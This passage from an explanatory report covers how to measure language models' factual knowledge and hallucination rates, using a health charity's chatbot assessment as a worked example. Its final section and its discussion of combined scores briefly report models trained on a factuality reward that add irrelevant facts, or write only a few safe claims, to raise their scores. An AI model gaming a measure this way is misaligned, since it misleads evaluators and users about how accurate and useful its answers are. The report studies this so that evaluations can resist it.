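Two experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest why. In one, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated to match its length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler questions. Using the phrase once helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to help. But real reasoning worked better than filler of any length, and very long filler lowered accuracy again.

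In the other experiment, they extracted the related facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For instance, recalling that a band came from Manchester might help a model recall where the band first played. But the model sometimes invented these intermediate facts, and when it did, its final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

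Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but did not know directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps models retrieve stored facts, though it may also help them work out answers from other facts. The benefit was less clear in the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training for reasoning. Asking them to think step by step made them more likely to get a question right at least once in eight tries, but less likely to get it right consistently.

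Calderon and colleagues point out that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. But rare facts also had much more room for improvement, and thinking fixed a smaller share of their recall failures, about 55% compared with about 73% for popular facts.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to reason on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concludes that the models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this reasoning. An evaluator who leaves out the instruction may therefore get a lower score from the same model.

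### One set of facts, six scores

The table gives six measures of how much GPT-5 knows about WikiProfile, all for the same parameters and the same 2,150 facts.

| What counts as knowing a fact | Share of facts |
|---|---|
| Passing an encoding test, with the original context | 95% |
| Passing both direct questions or both reverse questions | About 88% |
| Passing all four questions, with or without thinking | 84% |
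| Passing both direct questions | About 79% |
| Passing both reverse questions | About 71% |
| Passing all four questions without thinking | 62% |

The approximate figures come from the published results for encoded facts and exclude facts that GPT-5 answered correctly without passing an encoding test.

The best figure to use depends on the purpose. Encoding is the most relevant for judging whether more training data would help. The direct questions suit someone who will ask the model one question at a time, always in the usual direction. A developer who needs the model to use a fact wherever it is relevant has reason to prefer the strictest test.

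A fixed-set score therefore also measures behavior. Even with the facts fixed, a(f) depends on the wording, the direction of the question, the context, the answer format and the time the model has to think. Changing these conditions can move the average by more than 30 points, even when the model's parameters stay the same.

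## Combining the two measurements in one assessment

Both scores depend on the test conditions, so anyone assessing a model should fix those conditions in advance to match how people will use the model. Suppose a health charity wants to know whether a particular model is accurate enough for a chatbot on its website that would answer questions about medicines.

### The order of work

The charity should start by writing down the decision it has to make and the results that would settle it. For example, it might reject the model if more than 1% of answers contain an error that could harm someone, or if the model gets more than 5% of a list of safety-critical facts wrong. People can easily relax a limit after seeing the scores, especially if they already like the model.

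It then needs to define the facts and the prompts. The facts might be the uses, usual dose, main interactions and safety in pregnancy of every medicine in a national drug reference. The prompts should come from the charity's own emails and search logs if possible, because public data gives only a rough idea of what people ask. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) classified over 1.8 million queries sent to chatbots. About 9% of the requests for information were about health, most prominently nutrition, drugs and medicines.

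Many of these requests have no single factual answer. Ceron and colleagues labelled 760 health queries by hand, 363 as factoid, such as "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?", and 397 as analytical, meaning that the answer requires judgment or advice. When they tested three models on queries from all subjects, 21% of the answers to analytical queries lacked a suitable disclaimer or referral to a professional, compared with 7% for factoid queries. An answer can contain only true claims and still lack a suitable disclaimer or referral, so the charity needs a separate check for advice.

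The assessment should also keep ordinary prompts separate from difficult ones. Difficult prompts help find dangerous mistakes, but only a random sample of ordinary prompts can show how common those mistakes are.

The next step is to run both measurements on the same version of the model, with the same instructions, reasoning effort and temperature. Published scores often can't be combined because they come from different settings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave each score as the highest achieved at any effort level. If a model's best knowledge score came from one level and its best output score from another, no user would get both at the same level. Settings can also be wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the tests.

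Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy, because this changes the behavior under test. He recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

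The charity should then check some facts both ways. SLAQ, which asks for each fact on its own and as part of a longer request, is a good starting point, but it doesn't cover facts that the model volunteers. To include those, the charity could take 200 claims from the model's ordinary answers, some true and some false, and turn each into a direct question in a new conversation. It could also take 200 facts from its list, write prompts likely to bring them up, and record whether each answer states the fact correctly, gets it wrong or leaves it out.

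Suppose a model writes a long answer about painkillers and falsely states that ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy. If it answers correctly when asked about this directly, the mistake came from how it wrote the long answer, and giving it more knowledge would probably not have helped.

Finally, the charity should report the two scores separately, along with the settings, the number of claims per answer and the share of refusals, before giving any combined score.

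### Reading the four possible results

Each score can be high or low relative to the limits the charity set or to other models' scores. Comparing with other models is safer when the questions come from a deliberately difficult benchmark.

| Output-based score | Fixed-set score | Likely explanation | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model knows the subject and writes about it accurately | New prompts and unpublished questions |
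| High | Low | Selective or cautious writing | Ask for longer and more detailed answers |
| Low | High | Facts lost or invented in long answers | Ask about the false claims directly |
| Low | Low | Missing knowledge or poor recall | Retest with answer options and more time to reason |

OpenAI measured its 2025 models in both ways. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. An accompanying chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, gives the share of claims in long answers that are false, also without web access. The prompts for these answers are FActScore's requests for biographies and LongFact's questions about concepts and specific objects, such as people and places.

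| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, incorrect | False claims, concepts | False claims, objects | False claims, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |

In biographies, gpt-5-thinking-mini has the same error rate as gpt-5-thinking, although it answered less than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. The smaller model probably writes more cautiously, since it also declined about half of the SimpleQA questions. To confirm this, an evaluator would need to know how many claims each model made, which the chart doesn't show. The evaluator could also ask gpt-5-thinking-mini for more detail. If it has been leaving out facts it is unsure of, its answers should either stay short or become less accurate.

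o3 shows the opposite pattern. It did almost as well as gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA but made over six times as many errors per claim in biographies, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap well. The grader is also unlikely to be the cause, because OpenAI used o3 to list and check the claims, and a model is more likely to grade its own writing too leniently than too harshly. Asking o3 direct questions about the facts it got wrong would help show what happened. If it answered correctly, it knew the facts but misstated them when writing the biographies. Otherwise, it probably guessed at details that gpt-5-thinking left out.

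Each pattern can have other explanations. For example, a model can score well on its outputs and badly on a fixed set because the fixed set is much harder than anything users ask. The charity can check this by looking at the results for common facts alone. If those are also poor, the difficulty of the set isn't the main reason.

If only the output score is low, the automatic checker may be failing to find evidence for true claims. Someone with medical training should check a sample of the rejected claims before the charity blames the model. The verdicts of the grader that OpenAI used for ordinary ChatGPT conversations matched people's on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI's review of the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did.

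If both scores are low, testers can check whether the model has stored the facts by giving it answer options or more time to reason. If it has, a developer could improve its recall through further training. The charity can't retrain the model, so it should choose another one or test the same one with search.

Two high scores are the best result, but they apply only to the prompts and facts tested. If users also ask about herbal remedies and the drug reference doesn't cover them, the charity has no evidence about whether those answers are accurate.

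### One set of answers, two averages

Suppose the charity divides its facts into three bands, common, moderately common and rare, and asks the model 400 questions from each. The model gets 90%, 70% and 40% right. Its average accuracy for the whole domain depends on how much weight each band receives.

| | Common | Middling | Rare | Weighted score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 40% | | |
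| Weights by user demand | 70% | 25% | 5% | 82.5% | 1.2 points |
| Weights by number of facts | 5% | 25% | 70% | 50.0% | 1.8 points |

With demand weights, the score is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.825. This estimates how often the model answers correctly when a typical user asks for a fact. Weighting the same 1,200 answers by the number of facts instead gives 0.50, which estimates the share of the whole drug reference that the model gets right.

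If W is a band's weight, p its accuracy and n its number of questions, the standard error of the weighted score is:

SE = √(Σ W² p(1 − p) / n)

The second average has a larger standard error because it gives a large weight to the rare band, where accuracy is close to 50% and random variation is therefore greatest. A charity that cared only about the demand-weighted score could instead ask roughly 720 common, 395 middling and 85 rare questions. This would cut that score's standard error from 1.2 to 1.0 points with the same total number of questions.

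Neither set of weights accounts for harm. A rare interaction between two drugs may matter more than any number of common facts about vitamins. It is better to keep safety-critical facts in a separate list with its own limit, because averaging them with many harmless facts could hide a serious weakness.

The model's real answers still need checking even with a demand-weighted score, because demand describes what users ask about, and an answer usually contains other facts as well. Suppose the model adds so much detail to its answers about common medicines that 50% of its claims concern common facts, 30% middling ones and 20% rare ones. With those weights, the expected precision is 74%, not 82.5%.

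Even that figure assumes that the model is equally accurate on facts it volunteers and facts it is asked for, and that every claim corresponds to something on the list, which an invented side effect does not. The charity therefore has to check real answers and compare their precision with the 74%. If the measured precision is 84%, the model is probably choosing facts within each band that it is more likely to get right. If it is 60%, the model is inventing facts or misstating ones it gets right when asked, or the checker is rejecting true claims. The comparison removes most of the effect of the covariance between exposure and accuracy, so the remaining difference is easier to interpret.

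### Why 3,000 claims can count as 441

Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If a model confuses two medicines with similar names, it may get the use, the dose and the side effects all wrong. The usual formula for a standard error treats every claim as independent, so it makes the score look more precise than it is.

Miller adapts a method from the social sciences, clustered standard errors, to tests in which questions come in related groups. The same formula works for claims grouped by answer. If sᵢ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and s̄ is the average over all n claims, then:

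SE²(clustered) = SE²(usual) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different claims from the same answer. When claims within an answer are unrelated, the products cancel out on average and the two standard errors are about equal. If every answer contains m claims and any two claims in it have a correlation of ρ, each of the n(m − 1) products averages ρ times the variance, so the formula simplifies to:

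SE²(clustered) = SE²(usual) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100 answers of 30 claims each, with a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 3,000 claims therefore carry about as much information as 3,000 / 6.8 = 441 independent ones. If the measured precision is 90%, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 points rather than 1.1.

Checking more claims from the same answers hardly helps. With this correlation, 100 answers can never be worth more than 500 independent claims, however long the answers are. Collecting more answers and checking a random selection of claims from each is much better. Ten claims from each of 300 answers also make 3,000 checks, but they are worth about 1,071 independent claims.

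The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the charity should calculate the real value from its own data. The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula. On another reading test, RACE-H, the two standard errors differed by only about 10%. He recommends reporting the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

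In three of the four subject areas in *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) used 100 conversations with three answers each and checked up to five claims per answer. They describe the resulting 1,500 claims as enough for a reliable estimate. But if claims from one conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 395 independent claims. Some correlation is likely, because between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. The largest differences in their results are far too big to be noise, but a difference of two or three points could easily be noise.

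When comparing two models, the charity should give both the same prompts and calculate the difference in score for each prompt. Some prompts are hard for every model, and taking the difference removes much of that shared variation. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.4 points, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 2.0 points when the models' results are uncorrelated across prompts, and 1.4 points when their correlation is 0.5.

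These formulas work badly for small samples and rare errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Suppose the charity checks 100 answers and finds no harmful errors. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better rule of thumb is that after n answers without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The charity would therefore need around 300 answers without a harmful error to support its limit of 1%. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles grouped data and paired comparisons, so evaluators don't have to program the formulas themselves.

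### Models that can search

Many chatbots now search the web before answering. An output-based test with search measures the whole system, including the search engine, the pages it finds and how well the model uses them. A closed-book test, which allows no search or documents, measures only the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. If someone compares a model's closed-book score with its accuracy with search, most of the difference may be unrelated to how the model selects facts.

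The charity should run both measurements twice, once with search on and once with it off, to separate the effects. It should use unpublished questions, since a search tool might find a public benchmark's answers online.

Search can make a test of short questions too easy. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with search, compared with the 55% that OpenAI reported without it. Since an estimated 3% of SimpleQA's answers are wrong, there is little room for improvement.

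Results for longer answers vary much more. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers the same biography prompts as the company's results without browsing. HalluHard tests more specialized subjects. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write the medical questions in an exam style, based on published guidelines such as those of NICE, a British public body. The model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim, and another model asked two follow-up questions.

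| Prompts | Model | Error rate without search | Error rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Biographies | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| HalluHard, medical guidelines | Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| HalluHard, medical guidelines | GPT-5.2-thinking | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| HalluHard, legal cases | Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| HalluHard, legal cases | GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 35.6% |

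HalluHard counts a claim as an error if the cited source is wrong or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so the medical figures do not mean that 85.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were false. A model without search has to cite documents from memory, which is harder than remembering the facts in them. The figures with search are more worrying, because the model could have read its sources.

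For questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues report wrong references separately from claims that the cited source doesn't support. Search mostly solved the problem of wrong references, which fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2-thinking. But the model's share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that the models couldn't open many of the papers, which were PDF files. A charity that tests a chatbot with search should check that each linked page exists and supports the claim.

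Search mostly didn't improve answers to real users' factoid queries, though Ceron and colleagues had expected it to. On a factuality scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 went from 0.890 to 0.896 with search, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved significantly, from 0.867 to 0.916. One explanation that fits these results is that search helps most when a model lacks the facts, and ordinary users often ask about things it already knows. Errors by the automatic checker could also hide a small improvement.

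Closed-book tests are arguably unnecessary when the product always searches, since users never see the model without search. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs knowledge to search well. For instance, it may have to recognize an acronym before it can write a useful query. They also suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate can work well with search, because it can tell when to look something up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when a test gives no credit for declining.

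The charity should give the most weight to the output-based test with search when making its decision. The closed-book results are still useful for understanding errors, and they show what would happen if the search tool failed or the model did not use it.

### Should there be a single score?

People often want one number because they have to choose one model. A combined score can also discourage some kinds of gaming, such as writing only a few safe claims to raise precision.

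The main difficulty is choosing the weights. Cheng and colleagues calculate the FACTS Score as the plain average of four tests, which cover answers based on a supplied document, questions about images, parametric knowledge and search. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same FACTS Score.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| Images | 46.9 | 44.1 |
| Parametric knowledge | 63.2 | 55.8 |
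| Search | 63.9 | 77.7 |
| FACTS Score | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| With 70% of the weight on search | 63.2 | 71.3 |

The last row uses an invented weighting for someone who mainly needs a chatbot with search. It turns a negligible difference into an eight-point lead for GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four tests separately for the fullest picture, and they publish the average to make comparison easier.

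The tests also have unequal influence on the ranking, even though each counts for a quarter of the total. Across the 15 models, scores for parametric knowledge span about 61 points and those for search only 24, so a model can gain or lose far more places through its parametric knowledge than through its use of search.

AA-Omniscience's index has a different problem, because wrong answers cancel out right ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from a net score for closed-book questions. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, but its net score was almost the same. A charity worried about harmful errors might prefer Mythos 5, while someone who checks every answer might prefer Mythos 5.1. Averaging over subjects can also hide differences between models. In the first AA-Omniscience results, the top models in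 the six domains came from three companies, which is why Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing a model by its intended use.

An assessment can combine two measurements by counting only the answers that pass both, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. The image test in the FACTS Score counts an answer as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing the graders know to be true. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, but did both in only 44.1%. This last figure measures how often a user gets an answer that is both complete and free of known errors, which an average of the other two would not.

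The charity could use the same approach for its medical answers, with doctors listing the essential facts for each prompt. For the final decision, separate limits are better than an average, because an average would let excellent biographies of chemists offset a model's failures on safety-critical facts. A combined score is more useful for ranking the models that have met every limit, if the charity chooses the weights and publishes the separate scores.

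### When developers train towards one measure

A score becomes less informative once developers train models to raise it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) shows how this happens with output-based scores. When the researchers rewarded a model for factuality alone, some facts in its answers became less relevant to the question, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

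Adding a reward for relevance raised the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answers to 54.4%, with precision 23.1 points higher and answers 23% more detailed than the original model's. Another version, trained with much more weight on detail, made 88% more claims than the original model with precision still 22 points higher, but the judge preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time. Someone who looked only at precision and the number of claims would have chosen this version.

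Length can also distort scores on medical tests. HealthBench grades open-ended health answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra before the adjustment (58.4 to 56.9), but its answers are about 30% longer. Astra scores higher after the adjustment (58.3 to 56.5). The size of the adjustment is a judgment about how much users mind long answers, so it helps that OpenAI publishes both sets of scores.

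A developer can raise a model's score on a fixed set of facts by teaching it only those facts. A combined score is harder to raise with such simple methods, but a model trained on it can still gain by adding irrelevant facts if the score doesn't measure relevance.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses different measures for training and evaluation. The training reward uses a checklist of facts and a model that estimates truthfulness, both prepared in advance so that training needs no searches. The final evaluation checks claims against retrieved evidence, and separately measures coverage and the overall quality of the answers. A model that had only learned to score highly on the training reward would be less likely to do well on all three evaluation measures.

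An outside assessor usually can't find out which measures a developer trained on, so the charity's best protection is to write its own prompts and questions, keep them private and have someone read a sample of the answers in full. It should repeat both tests whenever the developer updates the model, since an update can make the answers longer or more cautious without changing which facts the model knows.
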